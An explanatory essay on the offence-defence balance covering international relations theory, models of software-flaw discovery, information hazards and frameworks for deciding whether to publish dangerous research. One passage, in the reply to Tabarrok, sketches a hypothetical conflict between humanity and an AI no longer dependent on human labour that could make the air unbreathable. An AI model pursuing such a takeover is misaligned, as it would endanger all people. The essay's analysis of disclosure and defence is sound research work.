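# The offence-defence balance and restricting access to dangerous information

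## What does it mean for a technology to favour attackers or defenders?

People who have knowledge that could help someone do serious harm can publish it, share it with some people, or withhold it. A security researcher who finds a flaw in popular software faces this choice, as do biologists who learn what makes a virus more dangerous and an AI company whose new model turns out to be good at breaking into computers. Publishing informs attackers as well as defenders, withholding leaves defenders unaware of a weakness that attackers may find for themselves, and sharing selectively requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender.

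A common argument for restricting access to dangerous information is that attackers can sometimes use new knowledge almost at once, while defenders need time to write a software patch, develop a vaccine or get millions of people to install an update. By this reasoning, if open access would help attackers more than defenders in the meantime, defenders should have the knowledge first, and access should stay limited until their protection is in place. Where openness would help defenders more, the same reasoning favours publishing. Applying the argument therefore requires some way of telling which side a technology or piece of knowledge helps more. The usual tool is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given goal, form of conflict and set of actors.

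### From armies to investment ratios

The concept comes from the study of war. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of it in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage, because each state has more to fear from the others, and striking early or seizing more territory can look like the best way to hold on to what it has. When defence has the advantage, states can protect themselves without threatening each other much. Leaders can also misjudge which side has the advantage. In 1914 most European governments expected a short war that would reward the attacker, but trenches and machine guns favoured defenders, and the war was long.

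Part of Jervis's idea concerned how much one side must spend to offset the other's spending. Sean Lynn-Jones, another scholar of international security, expressed this as a ratio in 1995. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote his example in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019): if a state must invest $3 million in military capabilities to mount a successful offensive against a defending state that has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

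The ratio is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defences. At 3:1, an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. The ratio does not predict who will win a given war, because a rich attacker may be able to spend three times as much as the defender, while a poor one may be unable even to match the defender's spending. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the balance as how easily a state can turn resources into threat.

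A technology favours one side when it moves this price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool halves the cost of attacking and cuts the cost of the same defence by a quarter. The attacker now needs $1.5 million to overcome defences that cost $750,000, and the balance has fallen from 3:1 to 2:1. Both sides have gained, but the attacker has gained more. The tool is therefore offence-dominant in that setting, meaning that it helps attackers more, even though attacking still costs twice as much as defending. (A defence-dominant tool would push the ratio up.)

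Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, applies "offense dominant" to whole situations in a similarly relative way. Conquest is almost never easier than defence, so the phrase means only that attack is easier than usual. Such a shift can still matter a great deal. Suppose a state goes from having half its rival's forces to having twice as many. If attackers need a 3:1 advantage, the reversal means little, since neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If attackers need only 1.5:1, the state was vulnerable to conquest before and can now conquer its rival.

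Three years after Lynn-Jones proposed the ratio, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, offered a slightly different one. They compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has actually deployed. Their ratio can be 3:1 for a small defender and something else for a large one. If it were fixed at 3:1, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and $300 million just enough to beat $100 million. There is no particular reason to believe that, since a defender with twice the budget might be able to close a gap in its border. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that both definitions also treat success as all or nothing, which suits a conquest better than a cyberattack that knocks out half of a power grid. They address this with the contest success function, a formula that gives the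 attacker's expected success from what each side invests.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse with the balance

Jervis used "offence-defence balance" to cover both what each side's spending buys and whether moving first gives an advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann argued that first-strike advantage should have its own name, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference. No affordable defence can stop a large nuclear attack, so the attacker has a large cost advantage. Yet a state whose missiles would survive a first strike has no need to fire early, and its rival gains little by firing first.

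Whether a technology favours attackers or defenders is a separate question from whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed, after long arguments over which weapons those were. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman involved in the disarmament talks of the period, remarked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. A few items are easy to classify, such as bridging equipment, which Lynn-Jones mentions and which is mainly useful to an army crossing rivers inside enemy territory. But a balance can exist even when weapons cannot be classified. If two armies own identical tanks, one may still need three times as many resources to take a piece of ground as the other needs to hold it. Knowledge is like this more often than weapons are, since an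 engineer repairing a computer system and a thief breaking into it can use the same description of how it fails, yet one may benefit far more than the other.

### Why a device has no balance of its own

Inspecting a device is not enough to tell whether it favours attackers or defenders. Tanks led the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, but a French armoured reserve in the right place might have used tanks to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them.

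For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than of "the" balance. Each balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The actors may be a particular pair, such as England and France, or a typical pair within a system of states. When scholars describe how "the" balance shifted over the centuries, they usually mean the balance for European states trying to capture territory. There is no reason for the balance in sabotage or espionage, for example, to have shifted with it.

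Scholars disagree about which factors besides technology should count towards the offence-defence balance. Lynn-Jones at first defended a narrow definition based on technology alone, which in principle gives one value for the whole world at a given time, since new weapons spread quickly between major powers. Jervis also counted geography, because oceans, rivers and mountains slow attackers. Van Evera's still broader definition adds military doctrine, the social structure of states and their alliances, so a dependable ally can help a defender as much as a new gun can.

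In computer security, the same flaw and fix can favour attackers or defenders, depending on who is defending and what the attacker wants. If one firm installs a fix on the night it comes out, but a hospital has old machines that it cannot take offline for months, publishing the flaw along with the fix might protect the firm and expose the hospital. The attacker's goal matters because a criminal gang that will take money from anybody only needs to find the slowest defenders, whereas a spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences.

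### Is the notion too vague to use?

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy argued, with some justification, that the offensive/defensive balance was too vague to be useful in analysis. Writers had used the phrase for the ease of conquest, the character of particular weapons, the cost of overcoming a defence and the incentive to strike first, and the same technology can favour attackers in one of these senses and defenders in another. According to Lynn-Jones, critics of later, broader definitions like Van Evera's thought they included too many factors for the balance to be measured. They also suspected that the main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, had become true by definition.

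Lynn-Jones concedes part of the point. Scholars, Lynn-Jones argues, should specify several balances, whether global, regional or between two states, each with its own causes and predictions, instead of looking for one true balance. A narrowly specified balance can then be assessed, at least roughly. Lynn-Jones imagines an annual exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in California. The defending commander must hold a position and gets a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons at current prices. The attacking commander gets larger and larger sums, and the two sides repeat the engagement until the attackers win every time, or 70 or 90 percent of the time. The year's balance is the sum the attackers need to reach this threshold, which must stay the same from year to year.

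Such a number would be arbitrary, but so are others that people rely on. The US consumer price index tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy, and official fuel-economy figures come from artificial driving tests, yet both still reveal trends. Lynn-Jones admits that the exercise could not easily produce figures for past eras and could not show what leaders at the time believed the balance to be.

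The second limit is serious for the theory of war because beliefs about the balance may matter more than the balance itself. Van Evera concludes from three historical case studies that the perceived balance has even larger effects than the real one, and that states perceive offence dominance more often than it exists. Lynn-Jones cites other researchers who tested whether the balance explains the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars and concluded that it does not.

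Much of this dispute is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to publish a finding. That person needs to compare particular attackers with particular defenders for a particular use of the knowledge, not explain why wars start, and the narrow version of the concept seems good enough to frame that comparison. The balance is harder to measure. Nobody can rerun an epidemic many times with different budgets, so many judgements about dangerous knowledge will be estimates, which can be wrong in either direction. The generals and ministers Van Evera described tended to overrate the attacker. It is an open question whether people who judge software flaws or virology do the same.

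### From weapons to knowledge

Many writers on cyber conflict extended the concept beyond armies by replacing the language of conquest in the older definitions while keeping the ratio between the resources each side needs. Knowledge fits these definitions because it changes how much each side needs. A published software flaw, for example, makes it easier for an attacker to find a way in and for a defender to find out what to repair. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe have since built a framework for disclosure decisions around this kind of comparison.

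Unlike a tank, knowledge spreads, and nobody can take it back. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes how a country can invent new weapons and tactics, have them observed or stolen by its enemy, and then face them in war. How much this hurts the country depends on the two sides, so a judgement about the offence-defence balance can inform a decision about research. For example, the paper suggests that the United States might choose not to push the development of electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. The country depends so heavily on electronics that effective weapons of this kind would help its adversaries more than they would help the United States.

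Bostrom's general term is *information hazard*: a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information does plenty of harm as well, but the definition excludes it. The typology is long, with more than thirty kinds of hazard, and it extends to the spoiled ending of a story. Four kinds bear on attack and defence:

- *Enemy hazard*: an enemy or potential enemy obtains information and becomes a greater threat.
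- *Data hazard*: the danger lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- *Idea hazard*: a general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work those out. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough.
- *Attention hazard*: the information is already public, and the danger comes from pointing to it. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and someone who singles out the most potent ones saves the adversary a long search.

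An enemy hazard can arise through a data, idea or attention hazard, and restriction works better against some of these than others. An author can sometimes avoid a data hazard by describing a result without the dangerous specifics, but with an idea hazard, the summary may already give a skilled reader what they need. Attention hazards are the most awkward for defenders, who usually have to discuss their worst weaknesses with one another to fix them. As Bostrom notes, clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, for example, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

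Much of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning useful for both harmful and beneficial purposes. Calling knowledge dual-use or an information hazard does not settle what its holder should do. Dual-use knowledge may favour either side, and the term "information hazard" refers to a possible harm without accounting for the benefits. A notice about a software flaw can therefore be dual-use and hazardous and still help defenders more than attackers. Bostrom deliberately does not weigh the harms against the benefits, but his paper starts from a presumption, shared by most people, in favour of finding things out and spreading the results, with accepted exceptions such as national security and patient anonymity. Anyone who accepts that presumption will expect whoever wants to restrict access to show that attackers stand to gain more.

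## If both sides get better tools, who gains?

Some tools, such as programs that find flaws in software, work equally well for attackers and defenders. If a criminal and the company that wrote the software both get a better flaw-finding program, it is not obvious whether the company ends up safer. In the models that Garfinkel and Dafoe built in 2019, equal improvements usually favour one side, and which side gains depends on how much both could already do.

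### Scaling up a contest

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the contest success function as F, with A for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests, and S for some measure of how well the attack goes:

E[S] = F(A, D)

E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average over many repetitions of the same contest. Each side's investment can be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as armoured divisions, or in what that side gives up by spending. S might be the area of captured territory, and the choice of S can change which side seems to be ahead. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a controlled contest in which AI agents attacked and defended computers. How well the defenders did depended on the criterion for success.

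Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. *Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. This inverts Lynn-Jones's ratio, so 3:1 becomes 1/3, and a higher number means an easier attack. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the success the attacker can expect at a given ratio of the two investments, such as one to one.

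Either measure can change as both sides spend more. The scaling is offensive if the measure rises, which means attacking is getting easier, and defensive if it falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which increased spending by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

A border wall shows why this might happen. A wall along half the border is worth little, because the attacker can walk round it, so finishing it much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe see a real case in the German invasion of France in the Second World War. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap. If both countries had had twice the resources, France would plausibly have done better.

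### Gaps and saturation

Their model of a ground invasion illustrates the same point with numbers. The front has N points where the attacker might strike. At most M units of force are useful at one point, because troops packed too tightly get in each other's way. Defenders have cover, so the attacker needs B times the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker puts M units at as many points as it can. S is the size of the force that gets through.

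Suppose there are 10 points, each with room for 1 unit, and the attacker needs a 2:1 advantage.

- With 1 unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through.
- With 3 units each, the defender has 0.3 everywhere. The attacker strikes at three points and gets 0.4 through at each, or 1.2 in total.
- With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 everywhere, which is just enough to stop a full unit. Nothing gets through.

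Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first part of this pattern *gap exploitation*. The attacker uses surprise to hit thinly defended points, and a bigger army can exploit more of them. They call the second part *defensive saturation*. Space is finite, so as both forces grow, the defender eventually leaves no gaps. The Normandy landings of 1944 fit this account fairly well. The Allies hid their choice of beaches, which forced the German army to spread out, but they still struggled to get ashore. One beach was congested even with the forces they had. With far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible landing site more comfortably.

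Some defenders can never reach saturation. In a simple model of missile defence, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting the missile it is aimed at. If a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile and each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, 4 percent of the missiles get past. On average, that is 0.4 out of 10 or 4 out of 100, so larger arsenals on both sides mean more hits on the ship. To saturate its surroundings, the ship would have to put up a virtual wall of interceptors, which would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect purely offensive scaling for missiles. For drone swarms, which can hover and coordinate, they think eventual saturation is plausible but far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so we can't assume their result holds there.

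### The arithmetic of software flaws

In the software model, S is the number of zero-days the attacker acquires, a zero-day being a flaw that an attacker knows and the people able to fix it do not. N is the total number of flaws in the defender's systems. A and D are the effort that attacker and defender put into searching, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The formula is:

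E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds one flaw per unit of effort until none are left, so it finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A. The defender likewise finds min(N, D), so the rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Because the two sides search independently, the same share of the attacker's finds will be zero-days.

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each put 20 units of effort into looking for them, the attacker finds 20. The defender misses 80 percent of those, which leaves 16 zero-days, the flaws that only the attacker has found. At 50 units each, there are 25 zero-days. At 90 units each, there are only 9, because the defender has also found nearly all the flaws.

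| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Effort an attacker would need to expect one zero-day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 |

The middle column is success-from-a-ratio for equal investments. Dividing the first column by the last gives ratio-for-success, with one expected zero-day as the threshold. Both measures happen to give 16, 25, 9 and 0.99 here.

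This derivation of the turning point starts from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula but does not appear in their article. While neither side has found everything, the formula gives the number of zero-days as A(N − D)/N. If each side adds a small amount of effort x, this becomes (A + x)(N − D − x)/N. The increase is x(N − A − D)/N − x²/N, and the x²/N term is negligible when x is small. The number of zero-days therefore changes at a rate of (N − A − D)/N per unit of effort added by each side.

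This rate is positive when A + D is less than N, so equal gains hurt the defender until the two sides' combined effort reaches the number of flaws, and help after that. At 20 units each, another unit on both sides adds about 0.6 zero-days. At 60 units each, it removes about 0.2. When A and D are both small, the attacker's extra unit probably finds a flaw the defender has missed, while the defender's extra unit is unlikely to find one of the few the attacker has found.

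Better tools often multiply what each side can do instead of adding the same amount to both, and that changes the answer when the sides start out unequal. If the attacker begins with 10 units and the defender with 30, the attacker has 7 zero-days at first, 8 if both sides double their effort, and 3 if both triple it. If the starting positions are swapped, the attacker has 27 zero-days, then 48, then 63. Under proportional growth, the number of zero-days peaks once the defender has found half of all the flaws, unless the attacker finds all of them first. So a defender who starts far behind can lose from several rounds of equal improvement.

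The outcome is worse for the defender if only the attacker improves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which covers organisations with lagging defences, warns that AI could replace the human labour that has so far limited the number of attacks. If the defender stays at 20 units while the attacker goes from 20 to 80, the attacker's zero-days rise from 16 to 64.

Counting zero-days may also make the defender's position look better than it is. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attacker can sometimes do a great deal of damage with one critical flaw. At 90 units each, the attacker still has an expected nine zero-days to choose from, and that number does not fall below one until both sides have found about 99 of the 100 flaws. However, the update also notes that attackers commonly have to complete several steps after getting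 in, and defenders may detect them at any of these.

### Three assumptions under strain

The formula assumes that no new flaws appear, that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, and that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered relaxing several of their simplifications, including the lack of correlation, and concluded that reasonable adjustments leave the basic mechanism intact. They seem to be right about the mechanism, but some adjustments move the turning point a long way, and one can remove it entirely.

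The assumption about repair matters most. Let r be the share of discovered flaws that the defender repairs. Before either side has found everything, the number of flaws the attacker can use is A(N − rD)/N. Some of these are no longer zero-days, because the defender knows about them. At 90 units each, the attacker has 9 usable flaws if the defender repairs everything it finds, about 25 if it repairs four-fifths, and nearly 50 if it repairs half. With equal effort on both sides, the peak in usable flaws moves from N/2 to N/(2r). If r is a half or less, the peak never comes before the attacker has found every flaw, so equal gains never help the defender.

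One estimate of r comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI identified 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent, or about four-fifths of those it found, according to the same *International AI Safety Report 2025* update. This is encouraging, but real users also have to install the patch, and many are slow to do so. Provos (2026), in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, argues that faster patching cannot keep up with AI-driven discovery, and that developers should build software in ways that make whole classes of bug irrelevant. In the formula, this means reducing N instead of raising D. With 40 flaws instead of 100, and 20 units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 10 zero-days instead of 16, and any further equal gains favour the defender.

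Overlap between the flaws each side finds mostly helps the defender. If both sides ran identical tools and found the same 20 flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days instead of 16. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that automated tools will overlap more than human researchers, who search in more varied ways. They call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous because more searching favours the attacker at first, while more overlap favours the defender. However, an attacker who knows which tools defenders use can look elsewhere, which would reduce the overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla's claim that defenders rarely find the flaws attackers hold fits the early part of the curve.

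AI may also remove a protection that defenders now get from the correlation among an attacker's attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) observes that the attempts in a large automated attack on a given target, such as one by a worm or botnet, typically all fail or all succeed. AI could make the attempts more original and so more independent. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 1 percent if they are copies and 63 percent if they are independent.

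The remaining assumption is that the stock of flaws is fixed. In practice, programmers add flaws as they write new code, and defenders can saturate a system only if they find flaws faster than that. Garfinkel and Dafoe include this condition when they discuss the long run. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) put it at the centre of their model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. New flaws keep arriving, and each one stays open until the defender finds it and it has passed through a queue for repair. In the meantime, attackers gather around it and attract others. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers multiply more slowly than the defender discovers flaws, and more slowly than the defender's spare patching capacity, which is its patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. If either condition fails, the expected number is infinite because a few flaws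 stay open for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no upper limit, even though attackers don't exploit every flaw endlessly.

Equal improvements can push a system over this threshold. In an invented example with ample patching capacity, each active attacker attracts new ones at a rate of 3 a month and moves on at a rate of 2, so attackers multiply at a net rate of 1. The defender keeps ahead by discovering flaws at a rate of 1.5. AI then doubles the rates of attraction and discovery. Attackers now multiply at a rate of 6 − 2 = 4, and discovery, at 3, falls behind. If AI also made attackers move on twice as fast, they would multiply at a rate of only 2 and the defender would still be ahead. The result therefore depends on which rates AI speeds up, and there is little reason to expect all of them to change together. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which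 attackers lose interest in a flaw after a while. The number of exploits then stays finite, which looks more realistic for most flaws. In both versions, they advise defenders with a fixed budget to set the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity, since speeding up only one leaves the other as a bottleneck.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a related model. In one case, AI multiplies attackers' capabilities by four while defenders get no help, and the expected number of open flaws rises substantially.

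All of these calculations treat both sides' investments as fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) treats them as choices that respond to each other. In that model, attackers can use AI to wear down defences as well as to strengthen their attacks, so the more a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains from investing in AI. Some of an attacker's spending can therefore be a response to the defender's own spending.

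The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It notes that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools for defence because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't face. For software, the best starting guess still seems to be offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which improvements favour attackers at first and defenders later. This assumes that defenders can fix most of the vulnerabilities they find; otherwise, the advantage may never shift to them.

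### Holes, guards and forgeries

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham sketched four deliberately loose models of what happens when AI improves both sides' abilities. Which side gains depends on the model.

Two of them are about holes in a defence. If the defender can plug every hole it finds, better searching on both sides favours the defender because the holes run out, which is another case of saturation. But some defenders can only watch the holes they know about. A hospital that cannot take its old machines offline is in roughly this position, since knowing about a weakness only tells its staff where to look for intruders. If such a defender has limited attention, better searching on both sides favours the attacker, who finds more places to try than the defender can guard.

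The other two models concern forgery. The attacker offers an item, the defender examines it, and both have the same imperfect detector. In one model, the defender cares about a property of the item itself, such as the quality of a shipment of wool. A better detector favours the defender, and a perfect one would catch every bad shipment. In the other model, the defender cares about a fact outside the item, such as whether a letter was really written in the eighteenth century, but can examine only the letter. A forger with the detector can keep adjusting the letter until it passes, so a better detector helps the forger, and a perfect one makes perfect forgeries possible.

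In line with this division, Cunningham guesses that AI will favour defenders in finding flaws in servers and open-source software, and attackers in writing tailored phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The first guess depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws they find. The forgery models also assume that the forger has access to the detector and can practise against it. If examiners could keep the detector to themselves, a better one would help them in both versions.

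### Has the balance ever moved much?

A modeller can get either answer by choosing the assumptions, so it makes sense to check what happened when technology changed in the past. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok did this in 2023 and concluded that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, even during technological revolutions.

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of war deaths as a share of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The rate fluctuates widely but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. The second example is computing, where costs have fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s without either hackers or defenders winning outright. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which was faster than the economy but, in Tabarrok's view, no faster than one would expect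 as more of the economy moved online. The third example is biology, where the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are usually defenders as well. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own. If a technology makes attacking easier, it helps and threatens the same people, so the balance of power between them may not change much.

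*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to this essay, objects that deaths in war do not measure the balance. Each balance is specific to its actors and objective, so it cannot be inferred from a worldwide death rate. Deaths could also rise with an advantage to either offence or defence, because offensive advantage should make wars more common and defensive advantage can make them longer. The First World War, for example, was both defence-dominant and extremely deadly. Changes in territory would be a better indicator. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled much less than 1 percent. This suggests that conquest has been easy at least some of the time.

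The reply's second objection seems to be the strongest. A long-run average can be stable while the balance swings widely around it, and one swing may be enough to destroy one side. Many states and societies have disappeared because a neighbour had the advantage for a few years, and the conqueror's later need to defend itself did not help them. The reply mainly concerns a hypothetical conflict between humanity and an AI system, which might not need to protect itself from its own weapons. For example, an AI that no longer depended on human labour could make the air unbreathable without much harm to itself. In that case, Tabarrok's explanation for the stability would not apply.

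There is also some disagreement about the trend. According to the reply, no war before 1600 in the data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, while several in each later century did. This could mean that weapons have become more destructive, which is not the same as favouring attackers. A reader suggested instead that modern wars involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population where it was fought but hardly affected the global figure.

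The computing evidence has a similar weakness. People decide what to put online partly by how well they can protect it, so losses can stay modest whether security is good or bad. In encryption, the balance clearly shifted towards defence. During the Second World War, teams of specialists could break an enemy's ciphers, but anyone can now download encryption that governments are not known to be able to break directly. Online shopping and banking depend on this encryption. Without that shift, there would be much less online to steal, and a graph of losses might look just as stable.

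In biology, most of the fall in sequencing costs happened while sequencing was still too expensive for a small group, and an attack would require more than sequencing. A few years of low prices without an attack therefore cannot rule out a change in the offence-defence balance.

People in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted a collapse in security. They would have been wrong, partly because defenders adapted, so forecasts that consider only the attacker's new tool deserve suspicion. But the idea that every attacker is also a defender applies much better to states than to terrorists, or to extortionists with little of their own to protect, and such people are a large part of the concern about publishing dangerous knowledge.

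### The worst case may be in the middle

So far, more advantage for the attacker has counted as worse for everyone else. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is not always true for states. In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A state that attacks wins with probability

m × a / (m × a + d)

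where a is the attacker's arms, d is the defender's, and m is the offence-defence balance. This is another contest success function. If the two states have equal arms, the attacker's chance is one in four when m is 1/3, one in two when m is 1, and three in four when m is 3.

States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. As m rises, peace continues, but each state has to buy more arms to deter the other. Eventually states can't afford enough arms to deter an attack, and war breaks out. Up to this point, the result agrees with the traditional view.

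Beyond that point, further offensive advantage can leave the two states better off. One reason is that extra forces matter most when neither attack nor defence has an advantage. Under the formula above, if the two sides have equal forces, an attacker that adds 1 percent to its own raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when m is 1, but by only about 0.19 when m is 3 or 1/3. When attack has a large advantage, extra forces make less difference, so states commit fewer.

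The other reason is that wars are shorter when offence has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which either settles the matter or ends in stalemate. The probability of stalemate is 1/(m + 1), where m is offence's advantage over defence. The expected number of operations is 11 when defence has a tenfold advantage, 2 when offence and defence are even, and 1.1 when offence has a tenfold advantage. The relationship between offensive advantage and welfare is therefore U-shaped. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, second highest when offence does, and lowest in between, where states pay for huge armies and fight long wars.

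Napoleon's campaigns are one of their examples. In 1805, French armies could move fast and live off the land in central Europe. Napoleon invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1812, Russia's distances and poor farmland took away much of that advantage. Napoleon spent half a year assembling 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or were captured.

Bressler and colleagues qualify this argument, noting that leaders have often overestimated the attacker's chances, as in 1914. If a war would be ruinous even for the winner, as with nuclear weapons, neither state attacks, whatever the value of m. The model also leaves out the danger that the conqueror will be a bad government with no rivals left.

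The result is also hard to apply to software or pathogens because, in the model, a decisive war eliminates the loser and the winner never has to spend on arms again. Much of the benefit of a large offensive advantage comes from ending the rivalry, as when Japan's wars of unification led to the long peace of the Edo period. When a gang breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital still has to defend itself the next day. The U-shape is a reason to doubt that offensive advantage always harms states, but it gives little reason to expect a benefit for people whose attackers can come back, or for those facing a pathogen that spreads to everyone.

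## When does publishing dangerous knowledge help attackers more than defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws describes what happens when both sides get better at searching for them. Publishing a single finding instead gives both sides the same knowledge at once. Who benefits depends on what each side already knew and what it can do with the new knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that matter on each side. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only whether publishing a piece of research that could be misused will do more to cause that misuse or to prevent it.

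### What attackers gain

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. If attackers share freely, they may all get the knowledge as long as one group is able to discover it.

To use published research, attackers must also come across it and understand it, and it must contain enough for them to act on. Some publications include everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and practical skill. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too. For example, the design of a detection system may show them how to evade it.

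More capable attackers can apply more of what they read, but they are also more likely to have discovered it already. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

In an invented example, a novice has no chance of discovering a finding and a 5 percent chance of being able to use it once it is published. Publication might raise a competent engineer's chance of using it from 10 to 70 percent, and a state laboratory's from 90 to 95 percent. The engineer gains 60 percentage points, while the novice and the laboratory gain 5 each.

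Publishing some kinds of knowledge helps a wider range of attackers. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could make a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable attackers. If a finding comes with a ready-made program for exploiting it, publishing it helps even "script kiddies", slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's tools.

Authors deciding how much to release can consider who would benefit from each part of their work. In AI research, a new insight mainly helps skilled groups that were already close to it. Code matters more to less skilled users, since experts can often rebuild it from the paper. A trained model is most useful to people who could not afford to train one. Holding back the code may therefore keep a method from less capable attackers, although other researchers often later make published methods easier to use.

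### What defenders gain

Defenders also gain less from a publication if they would have had the knowledge without it. Warning them about a danger they already know about adds nothing, and they probably do know about it if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. A warning is more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication identifies one of them. Defenders must also be able to understand and apply what they read.

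Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to defenders:

- *Resources for finding a solution*: how many more people or organisations will work on the problem once they hear of it.
- *Availability of a solution*: whether a small change can remove the weakness or it is part of how the system works. Defenders may also be able to manage by detecting attacks, unless the attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.
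- *Cost of spreading the solution*: whether one organisation can fix the problem centrally or a large population has to act. People update software more readily than they replace hardware or change their habits.

Failure at any of these stages can cancel success at the others. A thousand extra researchers are no help if the problem has no solution, and a good solution protects few people if hardly anyone adopts it. Defenders do comparatively well at all three stages in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet.

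Shevlane and Dafoe don't say how much weight each factor should get, so two people could agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. The framework is most useful when one factor clearly outweighs the rest, as in two of their examples.

### Master keys and uranium centrifuges

Many offices, hotels and blocks of flats have locks that open with their own key or a master key. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, published a way for anyone with one ordinary key to work out the master key for the whole building. He warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) that no simple fix would fully protect a building that kept its master-key system.

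For Shevlane and Dafoe, the main difficulty here is that the solution is burdensome and hard to spread. Someone has to change the locks in each building by hand, and the owner loses a convenient system. A dishonest tenant could use the method the day it came out, while the owner might take years to respond.

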